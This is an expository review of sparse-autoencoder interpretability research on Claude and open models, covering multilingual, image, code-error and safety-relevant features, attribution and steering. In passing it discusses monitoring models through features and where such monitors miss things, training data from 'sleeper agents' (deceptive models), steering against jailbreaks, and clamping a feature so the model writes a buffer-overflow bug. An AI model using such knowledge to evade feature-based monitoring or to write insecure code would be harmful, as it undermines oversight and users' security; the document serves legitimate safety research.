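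Templeton and colleagues write that "many" features are multilingual but give no count. A count would require a random sample of features and a set of translated texts for each, and the paper has neither. Ronge and colleagues describe a coffee feature in Llama that also activated on German and Japanese text, but this is another selected example.

"Multilingual" can also mean several things. A feature may activate on the same idea in different languages (a shared concept), and the model may also use that feature for the same purpose in each language (a shared mechanism). The Wikipedia sentences are evidence only for a shared concept. Neither a shared concept nor a shared mechanism guarantees that the model, or a detector built from its features, works equally well in every language.

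### Photographs

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images as well as text. It turns an image into vectors that pass through the same layers as the vectors for words, so the dictionaries can also split the resulting activations into features. Although the dictionaries were trained only on text, the four simple features that the team had tested for specificity also activated on relevant images.

When the team looked for features specific to a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, features that activated strongly on many images regardless of content crowded out the informative ones. The team therefore discarded every feature that was active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift and ranked the rest by their activation on the bridge picture. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came first. The next two were 34M/25347244 and 34M/23363748, which activate on descriptions of places in San Francisco and on the city's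 phone numbers. Feature 34M/7417800, which activates on descriptions of landmarks and nature trails, came fourth.

Nothing in a photograph of a bridge looks like a phone number, so the model seems to have identified the place and activated features for other things it associates with the city. The phone numbers are therefore better evidence of a link between the picture and the concept than a feature for, say, red metal would be.

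The filtering was a sensible way to find what distinguishes one picture from another, but it also hid a problem with labeling features from text. Whatever text the discarded features respond to, their activity on images indicates little about the content, so a text-based label would be misleading there. Templeton and colleagues do not report how many features they removed or where the Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked before the filtering.

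Two safety-relevant features activate on images that their labels do not suggest. Feature 34M/1385669 activates on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also activates on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a concealed USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types. The unsafe-code feature, 1M/570621, activates on security vulnerabilities in programs and on pictures of people bypassing security measures. Both labels are probably too narrow. The backdoor feature, for example, may represent concealed access or surveillance in general, with software as a common example in text. The advertisements are weaker evidence for this broader meaning than the cameras because they presumably contain words that the model can read.

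The team picked the images by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons. Searching them can turn up surprising matches, but it can't show how often a feature activates on irrelevant pictures, because that depends on which pictures the team included. The specificity test used only text.

### The argument from images to safety

Templeton and colleagues consider the image results encouraging for safety. They hope that interpretability can one day help to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will also be safe in use. This requires features to keep their meaning on inputs unlike those used to train the dictionary, and images are an extreme example. The team was also encouraged by features that respond to both abstract discussions and concrete examples of a concept. They called both observations very preliminary.

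Claude 3 Sonnet had been trained on images as well as text, while the dictionaries had been trained only on text. If the model's training had already led it to represent the bridge's name and its picture along the same direction, the dictionary only had to detect a direction it had learned from text. The dictionary's success on images may therefore be due more to how the model organises its activations than to the dictionary's robustness.

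A greater safety risk is that a model in an unfamiliar situation might rely on directions that rarely occur in ordinary text, and the dictionary might have no features for them. Pictures of things the dictionary already has features for cannot test this. It would be more relevant to measure how much of the variance in image activations the dictionaries capture. The paper reports at least 65 percent for text but gives no figure for images.

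### Text features on images in open models

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tried a harder version of the image test, using dictionaries from a model that handles only text. The dictionaries, of 16,384 features each, were trained on Google's Gemma 2B and applied to an image-reading model that Intel had built from it. The researchers looked at which features came up most often for each category in a standard collection of 10,000 photographs, 100 for each of 100 categories. They also had to remove features that came up more than 1,000 times.

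| Photographs of | Layer | Label of the feature | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment | 30 |
| Dolphins | 10 | Underwater animals and marine research | 88 |
| Skyscrapers | 12 | Buildings and structures | 87 |
| Boys | 12 | Clothing and apparel products | 89 |
| Clouds | 12 | Divine creation and celestial glory | 92 |
| Clouds | 12 | Cloud computing and infrastructure | 89 |

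The matches make little sense in the first layer and improve greatly in later ones, which fits Anthropic's decision to look for abstract features in the middle of the model. Most of the features from the later layers suit the photographs, although the clothing feature is about what the boys wear.

The cloud computing feature is harder to explain. A photograph of the sky is related to data centres only through the word "cloud". The feature may respond to that word in all its senses, as one of Ronge and colleagues' Llama features did with "exposure", rather than to a single concept. We can't use the Golden Gate Bridge example to tell whether a feature responds to a word or a concept, because the bridge's name has only one common meaning.

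The counts also don't show how specific the features are. The limit of 1,000 allows a feature to come up in a tenth of the 10,000 photographs. The clothing feature came up for 89 of the 100 boys, but it may also have come up for hundreds of other people and objects.

In another experiment, Gallifant and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise objects, flowers and Indian dishes using features from PaliGemma 2, an image-reading model based on Gemma 2. They found the results promising but preliminary. A successful classifier is weaker evidence of shared concepts, because it can use any consistent difference between two kinds of picture. It would work just as well if a feature represented one thing in text and something unrelated in images.

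### How many features languages share

In March 2025, Anthropic published research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later model, that comes closer to the missing count for languages. The features came from a different kind of dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate the computations inside the layers instead of copying the residual stream. The researchers collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that activated anywhere in each version. If $A$ is the set of features active on a paragraph and $B$ the set active on its translation, their overlap is

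$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} ,$$

the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one. For instance, if each version activates 100 features and 50 of them are the same, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or one third. Some features activate on almost any text, so the researchers also calculated the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages for comparison.

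The first and last layers were highly language-specific, while the middle layers shared more features between languages. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially large for Chinese paired with English or French, which use a different script.

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries describe the middle of the model, where this later research suggests shared features should be most common. The 2024 paper's claim of "many" such features is therefore plausible, but it probably does not hold for layers close to the output. The overlap also depends on the model and the type of dictionary, so the figures for Haiku cannot replace a count in Sonnet.

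### Features for a single language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for the opposite kind of feature in Meta's small open model Llama 3.2 1B. They ran text in 15 languages through the model and measured the share of tokens in each language on which a feature activated. They then scaled these shares to add up to one, giving $p_1, \dots, p_{15}$, and calculated the entropy

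$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p_k \ln p_k .$$

A feature that activates in only one language has an entropy of zero, and one that activates equally often in all 15 has an entropy of $\ln 15$, about 2.7.

The researchers found 540 language-specific features among about two million, using a strict definition. A feature had to activate on more than 10 percent of the tokens and in at least 98 percent of the examples in its language, and less than half as often in every other language. A feature for one French idiom would fail these conditions even if it never activated in any other language, so the remaining features are not necessarily multilingual.

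Most of the 540 features are in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages are concentrated in the early to middle layers. Haiku's features were language-specific at both the beginning and the end of the model, so the two results agree only about the end. The two projects used different types of dictionary and defined shared features differently, which may explain the disagreement.

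Andrylie and colleagues also show that a label can omit a feature's language. A labelling model described one English-specific feature as responding to conversational fragments with filler words, and another as responding to numbers, dates and conjunctions in formal writing, without mentioning English in either label. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet could have the same problem if its label is based only on English passages, because a person or model reading them has no reason to treat the language as part of the concept.

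### Whether languages share a mechanism

A feature may activate in several languages without having the same effect in each. To test this, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified in the shared part of the computation, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in their simplified map of the computation for all three.

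The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used. When they instead replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also taken from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. This is much stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than activation alone, because features from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese ones. The synonym features needed about four times their natural strength to change the answer, so they may be only part of the mechanism.

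English still had a special role. Shared features for largeness often promoted English words more directly than French or Chinese ones, which depended more on additional language-specific features. This might be a result of training mostly on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models trained on different mixtures of languages. These models formed shared representations even when no language dominated the training data. Altering a small set of features in the last layers could also change the language of the output.

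In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared feature activations on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, then steered Google's Gemma 2 models with the features that differed most. Changing just one feature in one layer switched the output from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French in up to 90 percent of cases, with the best results in the middle to late layers. An automatic measure of similarity suggested that the output kept its meaning, though perhaps only loosely. In one example, the unsteered model explained that artificial intelligence is important because it helps to solve problems, while the Spanish continuation was mostly about human intelligence and how other animals lack it.

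Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, investigated when a model settles on its output language. They had the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B translate the same passage in two directions, one it handled well and one it handled badly. They then copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the activation from a different passage.

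When the successful direction was into English, copying had little effect before layer 15. By layer 16 it made much of the output switch to English. The activation from the wrong passage worked just as well, so it carried a preference for English rather than the passage's content. The correct passage began to give better results than the wrong one only at layer 17. The model selected a particular non-English language later, at around layer 24. The same order appeared in two other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, although the layers differed.

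These results complicate the idea that the middle of a model is neutral between languages, and they show a limit of dictionaries. The early preference for English behaved like a single direction, which is what a sparse autoencoder is meant to find, yet none of the feature sets that Qian and Scherrer tried reproduced its effect. A later distinction between closely related languages appeared clearly in the features, but changing the activation at the last token did not change the model's output language. This does not necessarily contradict Chou and colleagues, who steered from English into four languages that are easier to tell apart.

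### Unequal performance

Even when languages share much of a mechanism, a model can fail to use information in one language that it can use in another. Qian and Scherrer collected multiple-choice reading questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. They again copied the last token's activation from the successful prompt into the failing one. Accuracy was 22 percent when they copied it at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. With an activation from a different question, accuracy stayed at about 26 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The model could therefore respond to the failing prompt with an answer it had computed in the other language. However, the copied activation may have held little more than the choice of a letter, so the experiment does not show that the model processed the passage in the same way in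 both languages.

For safety, a practical question is whether a detector trained in one language works in others. Gallifant and colleagues tested this with toxic text in English, Spanish, Russian, German and Chinese, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. They added up each feature's activations over a text and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1:

$$F_i = \sum_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t), \qquad b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_i > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

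A simple classifier then learned to separate toxic from harmless texts on the basis of these ones and zeros.

The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A classifier trained and tested on English could score over 0.99. English-trained classifiers scored 15 to 20 percent lower on Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained on each of those languages. Translating the texts into English first did not beat training on the original language. Much of what the classifiers learned from English therefore carried over, but anyone who tested such a detector only in English would overestimate how well it protects speakers of other languages.

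Some of the loss may come from the task, since people insult one another differently in different languages and a classifier trained on English cannot learn those differences. Differences in which features were most useful also contributed. Gallifant and colleagues compared the 20 most useful features for each pair of languages. The overlap, calculated with the same formula as in the Haiku experiment, was mostly between 0.06 and 0.26, or roughly two to eight shared features out of 20. The languages may still share concepts despite this low overlap, because a classifier may rely on one of several similar features in English and another in Russian.

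It is also unclear how much the dictionary contributed to the transfer. Gallifant and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the model's activations without splitting them into features. In the middle of the three layers they tested, the average F1 on the original texts was 0.794 with features and 0.792 without them.

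## Tests of abstraction in code and in multi-step answers

Templeton and colleagues call a feature abstract when it responds both to instances of a concept that look quite different and to discussion of the concept. Translations and photographs test this only partially, because a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and a Greek sentence about it concern the same object. A misspelt variable name and a division by zero have no object in common, but both are errors, so a feature that responds to both must depend on that or on something close to it.

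The team looked for such features in computer code, where there is usually a definite answer to whether a program is correct or whether a function adds its inputs. People can more easily disagree about whether a passage concerns neuroscience.

### A feature for errors

The first test used a short Python function that adds two numbers called "left" and "right". Its last line contains the typo "rihgt", an undefined name, so running the function produces an error. Feature 1M/1013764 activated on the typo and stayed active almost continuously after it. The team then varied the input to find out what the feature was responding to.

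| Input | Did the feature activate? | Explanation this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same slip in the languages C and Scheme | Yes | It responds only to Python |
| "Turn rihgt" in directions written in English | No | It responds to any typing error |
| A division by zero | Yes | It responds only to misspelt names in code |
| A function told to print a message −1 times | Yes | It responds only to misspelt names in code |

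The feature also activates on programs that overflow an array, add text to a number or assert that 1 equals 2. The team concluded that it represents a broad variety of code errors, though probably not all of them, and suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

Printing a message −1 times is not strictly an error, since Python runs the instruction and prints nothing. The feature may therefore respond to code that is probably a mistake, whether or not it fails. The paper does not include a useful control, a function that spells the name "rihgt" in both places and so would run correctly. Without it, odd spelling in code could still account for part of the response. Some of the passages that activate the feature most strongly also contain names such as "thisFunctionCrashes" and "notAValidPythonModule", which describe the problem in plain English. The "rihgt" and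 division examples contain no such hints, so they are better evidence.

Most of the code features the team describes are less general than the error feature. The team picked out features for basic elements of Python and found that some carried over to Java, a related language, but not to Haskell, a more distant one. They suspected that more abstract features span more languages, but the error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

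### Clamping the error feature

To test whether the model uses the feature, the team clamped it in prompts showing a Python session, in which a person types code and Python prints the result. When the adding function was correct, the model normally predicted that adding 1 and 2 would print 3. With the feature clamped to 3 times its maximum, the model instead invented an error message about Python being unable to add two integers. The message located the error in a file on someone's computer, although the session contained no file.

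The opposite experiment used the function with the misspelling, for which the model normally predicted the correct error message. With the feature clamped to −5 times its maximum, the model ignored the bug and gave the answer 3. When the team also added `>>>`, Python's sign for a new line of input, to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. The team noted that this rewriting depended on the details of the prompt.

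The feature could represent either an error in the code or an upcoming error message. In a Python session the two nearly always occur together, and an invented error message fits both interpretations. The corrected function fits the first better, as does the feature's response to the −1 example, where Python prints no error message.

Templeton and colleagues also tried to get the same effects without a dictionary. They took the model's activations on one or two examples with the concept, subtracted its activations on one or two examples without it, and added multiples of the difference while the model ran. For code errors, this did not usefully steer the model, but the feature did. The comparison favours the dictionary because the simpler method used so few examples, and the team accepted that the simpler method might do as well or better with more data.

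Each clamping result for the error feature comes from a single printed prompt, so it doesn't show how often the intervention would succeed. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often steering succeeded in Gemma 2 2B on a standard set of short Python problems. They chose one feature because it was active more often before correct answers than before incorrect ones. Steering with it repaired 4.04 percent of the programs the model had got wrong but broke 14.66 percent of those it had got right.

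Tahimic and Cheng chose another feature to predict failure. They read its activation at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any code, whereas the Claude feature responds to a mistake already in the text. Its F1 score was 0.821, and they recommend using it as an alarm. But F1 can be high for a detector that flags nearly everything. If 70 percent of the programs were wrong, flagging every program would score 0.82. A better measure here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen correct one. That was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

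Three of the ten tokens whose probability the same feature raises most are foreign words, which Tahimic and Cheng take as a sign that the feature still mixes unrelated meanings. But one of the three is the Japanese word for "none", and the English "none" is the top token, so at least this pair looks more like a concept shared between languages.

### A feature for addition

Feature 1M/697189 activates on the names of functions that add numbers. It activated on the name "bar" when the function was defined to add its inputs, but not when it was defined to multiply them. The name therefore can't explain the activation, but the plus sign could, since it appears only in the version that adds.

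A further test rules out the plus sign as an explanation. The prompt defines a function "foo" that adds, a function "goo" that multiplies, and a function "bar" that only calls one of the other two. The feature activated on "bar" when it called "foo" but not when it called "goo". The two versions of the prompt differ by a single letter, and both contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign. To tell them apart, the model has to connect the call inside "bar" with the earlier definition. This is a stricter control than any of those for the error feature, although the paper shows it for only one pair of prompts.

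To test the addition feature's effect, the team asked the model for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model normally explained the steps and answered 2. With the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs, although the multiplication sign was still in the prompt. Both changes are what one would expect if the feature stands for the operation that the function performs.

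The feature also seems to affect the model's answers when its activation is left unchanged. When the model had to run code containing an addition function, the feature was among the ten with the strongest estimated influence on the answer.

### Ablation and attribution

To ablate a feature, the researchers set it to zero at one token, let the rest of the model run, and measure how the prediction of the next token changes. Ablation avoids the extreme values that clamping needs because it removes a feature that is already active. Each measurement requires a separate run, so a prompt of 15 tokens with up to 300 active features per token could need about 4,500 runs.

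Attribution estimates the result of every ablation from one calculation. Before a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, it gives each of them a score called a logit. The researchers choose two tokens, A and B, and consider A's lead over B, which is $\ell_A - \ell_B$. They then calculate the gradient of this lead, a list of numbers showing how fast the lead would change with each entry of the activation $\mathbf{x}$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

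$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \left( \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(\ell_A - \ell_B) \right),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of the feature at that token and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction. In words, it is the strength of the feature multiplied by the amount that each additional unit of the feature would add to A's lead.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the lead. Its attribution is 2, so removing the feature should reduce the lead by about 2. This estimate is exact only if the effect is linear. If the effect stops growing once the feature reaches a strength of 3, a small change at 4 makes no difference, so the attribution is zero, even though removing the feature would reduce the lead by 1.5.

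Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature on two prompts. The effects of ablation correlated weakly with activation strength (0.12) and much more strongly with attribution (about 0.81). Attribution therefore accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the effects, and activation strength for little more than 1 percent.

In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels" with "sad" rather than "happy". One of the two most influential features responds to people's desire to be alone, and the other responds to sadness. The sadness feature is active on "John feels", before any word for sadness has appeared.

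### The steps behind "Sacramento"

The other prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles is in California, and California's capital is Sacramento. Claude 3 Sonnet answered correctly. The team measured how much each feature contributed to the difference between the model's scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany". Albany, the capital of New York, was the model's most likely alternative among capitals with one-token names.

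The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant (1M/391411), California (1M/81163), capitals (1M/201767), Los Angeles (1M/980087) and the Los Angeles Lakers (1M/447200). The prompt doesn't mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers, so the model must have supplied these itself.

The Lakers, California and Los Angeles features would have been hard to find by looking for strong activations, because they ranked only 70th, 97th and 162nd by activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the strongest attributions. Monitoring only a model's most active features could therefore miss the ones that determine its answer.

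As a control, the researchers asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (the Boston Celtics). The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. Ablation therefore identified features that mattered to the particular question, not just any features associated with Bryant.

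Neither experiment shows the order of the steps. All five features come from the same layer, so they cannot show whether the model went from Bryant to the Lakers, then to Los Angeles and then to California. Bryant's name might instead activate everything associated with him at once, and the California feature might then make Sacramento a more likely answer.

Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used baseline tokens other than "Albany", the method sometimes found features broadly related to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts, it mainly found features for the words in the prompt or for the output. They suspected that in these cases the model did most of the relevant computation before or after the middle layer, where their dictionaries could not detect it.

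### Changing the intermediate step

A more direct test of an intermediate step is to replace it and see whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using features from all the model's layers. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The correct answer is Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected a group of features that prepare the model to name a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

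This is good evidence that the model worked out the state on the way to the capital. The researchers also found a shortcut to the answer that operated alongside the two steps. They acknowledged that their examples were selected, since their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Later work on Gemma 2 2B shows that success like that in the Dallas example is common, at least for questions of the same form. For *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, grouped the influential features using their descriptions, and formed a group for the right state or country on 97 of the questions.

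GPT-5 mini also received each question, which may have guided its search for the group. Steering provided separate evidence, since suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely and doubling the group's strength made that answer more likely, including on questions Gemma had originally answered incorrectly.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) carried out swaps on a larger scale and with more kinds of question. They suppressed the features for one item, such as those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and strengthened the corresponding features for another. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the second item's answer. As a control, they repeated this with random features from the same layers.

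| What the question asks for | Pairs tested | Successful swaps | Successes with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| The author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| The founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| The first name of a picture's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled features did much better than random ones, but the results are weaker evidence for intermediate steps than the Texas swap is. For each pair, the researchers tried every combination of the features for the city, the state and the capital, searched for a suitable strength, and counted the best result. Some successful swaps may therefore have changed the answer without involving the state. The success rate also fell sharply on the questions about painters, so the results for state capitals are a poor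 guide to other subjects.

### From discussion of a danger to real cases

Abstract features would be useful for safety because people have written a great deal about the harmful things a model might do, but nobody can collect examples of them all. Templeton and colleagues hoped that a dictionary trained on text discussing a danger would also detect real instances of it. Their main example is the unsafe-code feature, 1M/570621, which activates both on code with security vulnerabilities and on general discussion of them.

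The way the researchers found the feature makes the example less convincing. They fitted a simple classifier to feature activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs and looked for features that distinguished the two. This search could only find a feature that responds to flawed code. To support the hope that features for discussion of flaws also respond to real flaws, researchers would have to choose features using discussion alone and then count how many respond to flawed code.

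Such a search could easily pick the wrong feature. The same dictionary contains feature 1M/598678, which the paper's appendix describes as responding to the word "vulnerability" in the context of security. Someone who tested it only on articles about security would think it was a good detector of security flaws, but it might stay inactive on a flawed program that never uses the word.

It is also unclear whether the dictionary learned the unsafe-code feature from discussion, since its training text presumably contained plenty of flawed code. The test with images was more demanding because the training text contained no images. An equally demanding test for code would remove the flawed programs from the training text, keep the discussion, and check whether the resulting dictionary still had a feature that responds to flaws.

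A vulnerability feature relies on the model's activations, so even in a dictionary that passed this test, it would miss any subtle vulnerability that the model itself fails to detect. Misspelt names and divisions by zero are easy to recognise, so the error feature's success with them doesn't show how well it would detect bugs that experienced programmers miss.

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used more realistic bugs. They took pairs of Java functions, one buggy and one repaired, and trained classifiers on dictionary features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2B. The best F1 scores on three collections of bugs were 0.89, 0.76 and 0.67. The 0.89 comes from a test on only about 36 functions. The 0.67 is no better than calling every function buggy, since half of them were.

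These classifiers also learned from labelled examples of buggy code, which the hoped-for method would not use. Their results are therefore evidence that features carry some information about real bugs, but not that a feature found through discussion would detect them.

A feature that responds to both discussion and real cases would cause false alarms if it were used to monitor a model. A feature for vulnerable code, for example, would also activate when a user asks how to avoid vulnerabilities. A larger dictionary might split it into one feature for discussion and another for flawed code, as the San Francisco feature split into narrower ones. That would reduce false alarms, but researchers could no longer use the discussion feature to find real cases.

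## Finding safety-relevant features: unsafe code and dangerous content

Templeton and colleagues found the unsafe-code feature, like most of their safety-relevant features, by looking for it. The 34M dictionary has roughly 12 million alive features, and spending ten seconds on each without a break would take almost four years. The team therefore needed ways to search for features on a chosen subject.

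### How the team searched

The researchers mainly looked for features by giving the model a single prompt about the subject and listing the features that activated most strongly on a chosen word. A language model had labeled the features in advance, which made these lists quick to read.

A single prompt also activates features for its punctuation, grammar and particular words. To exclude these, the team often used sets of prompts and kept only the features that were active on every prompt about the subject and inactive on "negative" prompts about something else. To find a feature for scams, one could, for example, use several scam emails as positive prompts and ordinary business emails as negative ones. This would exclude features for greetings or sums of money, which activate on both. The method favours broad features, since it excludes a feature for one kind of scam if any positive prompt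 describes another kind. Claude wrote some of the prompts, such as those about AI systems pretending to be good.

The classifier that led to the unsafe-code feature used secure and vulnerable programs adapted from earlier Anthropic research on "sleeper agents", models trained to be deceptive. It was linear, so it gave each feature a weight $w_i$ and classified each program by the sum $\sum_i w_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the feature's activation. Features with large weights were candidates for representing unsafe code. But with about a million features and only a few programs, many different sets of weights will separate the two groups perfectly, and a large weight may be a coincidence. Better evidence for this feature comes from the text and images that activate it and from clamping.

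Once the team had found one interesting feature, they could look at its nearest neighbours, the features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$ to its own. This similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The team also ranked features by attribution, the only one of these methods that selected features for their estimated effect on the output.

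Templeton and colleagues argue that this kind of search takes little work. A dictionary only has to be trained once, and finding a feature then usually takes one or a few prompts, whereas a conventional probe may need its own dataset for each concept. They also compared features with directions calculated from one or two examples, for seven concepts. For two of them, the simpler method worked about as well as the feature. For the other five, which included code errors, secrecy and self-improving AI, only the feature was useful. However, the team had chosen the seven concepts because steering with the feature worked. This excluded any concept for which the feature failed and the simpler method succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better in general.

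### Existence and frequency

A targeted search can show that a feature exists, but not how common such features are, because the researchers look only where they expect to find something. It also doesn't show how often a feature affects what the model does. A feature counts as alive if it activates even once in 10 million tokens, and the paper doesn't report how often the safety-relevant features activate in Claude's conversations with users.

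Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, searched a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B more systematically. They ran a collection of harmful prompts and a collection of general ones through the model and recorded the share of prompts in each on which a feature activated. If these shares are $p_h$ and $p_g$, the feature's score is

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_h}{1-p_h} - \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g},$$

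with a small constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A feature that activates on 1 percent of harmful prompts and 0.1 percent of general ones scores about 2.3. One that activates on 51 and 50 percent scores only 0.04, although the two shares differ by slightly more. Rare features can therefore rank highly.

In Li and colleagues' list of high-scoring features, one for copyright comes ahead of one for biological weapons. The score thus reflects the topics of the harmful prompts, not how serious the harm is. Li and colleagues counted every feature with a score above zero as safety-related, a loose standard that any subject slightly more common in the harmful prompts would meet. Examining the whole dictionary means researchers don't have to choose individual prompts, but the result still depends on which dataset they choose.

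Other researchers have compared good and bad answers instead of harmful and general prompts. *SAFER* (2025) applied this approach to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The formula used for the comparison affects which features are selected. Melo and colleagues chose features for their bug classifiers by the average absolute difference in activation between the buggy and repaired versions of each function. A feature that rises on half of the bugs and falls on the other half can rank as high as one that rises on all of them.

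Features found by comparing answers may also have no obvious connection to safety. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) compared harmful and harmless responses to harmful prompts. Of the ten features it examined, four activated strongly on safety-relevant text, while the other six seemed to affect the conversational context. Steering by this method still gave the best overall score of the methods compared on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Some of the six may have contributed nothing, but a search guided by labels would have missed any that did contribute.

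### The catalogue

The appendix of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper lists 90 further examples of potentially safety-relevant features, 68 from the 34M dictionary and 22 from the 1M dictionary.

| Group | Features | Examples of what the labels describe |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | 14 | Gender stereotypes; deepfake videos |
| Software exploits and vulnerabilities | 3 | Phishing attacks; backdoors in code |
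| Toxicity, hate and abuse | 6 | Racist claims about crime; profanity |
| Power-seeking behaviour | 7 | Desire to seize power; betrayal by friends |
| Dangers of artificial intelligence | 11 | Self-improving AI; how AI must not harm humans |
| Dangerous or criminal behaviour | 11 | Scam and spam emails; planning terrorist attacks |
| Weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks | 14 | Biological weapons; smallpox |
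| Deception and social manipulation | 10 | Tricking others; befriending someone for an ulterior motive |
| Situational awareness | 5 | Realising that a situation is not what it seemed; spying |
| Representations of self | 6 | Limitations of ChatGPT; ghosts |
| Politics | 3 | Criticism of the left; criticism of the right |

Claude wrote most of the labels, but the appendix doesn't mark which ones. The labels don't always support the group names. In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it, but the five labels in that group describe situations people find themselves in, such as suddenly feeling uneasy. One of the deception features, 34M/12576250, has a label about text that expresses an opinion. The catalogue also includes features for responses to harm, such as debunking myths.

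The wording of a label can change how dangerous a feature sounds. The team calls feature 34M/25499719 "Developing biological weapons" in the main text, which suggests technical knowledge, but labels it "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in the appendix, which suggests concern. The appendix label fits better, because the passages printed in the paper are general remarks about why such weapons are a threat.

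Several entries also overlap. Six labels in the weapons group mention biological weapons, and two more, with almost the same wording, concern modified viruses. As with the five coffee features in Llama, we can't tell from the labels alone how these features differ. Monitoring the subject would mean checking all of them, along with any that the search did not find.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that labels are a worse guide than activation statistics when searching for features. They selected prompts for safety training using features chosen either by an activation score or by a language model based on the features' labels. They then gave the trained models an F1 score out of 100 for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A Llama model scored 82.3 when the features were chosen by activation score and 74.4 when they were chosen by label. The difference was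 small for a Qwen model, which scored 87.1 and 85.9.

### Unsafe code and backdoors

Templeton and colleagues tested some of the safety-relevant features by clamping them. Their example for the unsafe-code feature, 1M/570621, is a short C program that copies "Hello, World!" and prints the copy.

Before copying a string of text, a C program has to reserve memory for it. "Hello, World!" has 13 characters, but C marks the end of every string with a zero byte, so the copy takes up 14 bytes. The function `strcpy` copies the zero byte, but `strlen` doesn't count it when measuring the string's length. The unaltered model correctly reserved `strlen(str1) + 1` bytes. With the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, the model reserved only `strlen(str1)` bytes, which is one too few, so the program writes the last byte into memory it hasn't reserved. This is called a buffer overflow, and attackers can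 sometimes use it to crash a program or take control of it.

Unlike the original, the altered program also never frees the memory it allocates. The third difference, a missing line break after the printed text, has nothing to do with security. All three changes are omissions, so the feature may make the model write careless code in general rather than insecure code in particular. Clamping the code error feature on the same task and comparing the results would help distinguish these possibilities, as would testing a task in which the insecure program is longer than the secure one.

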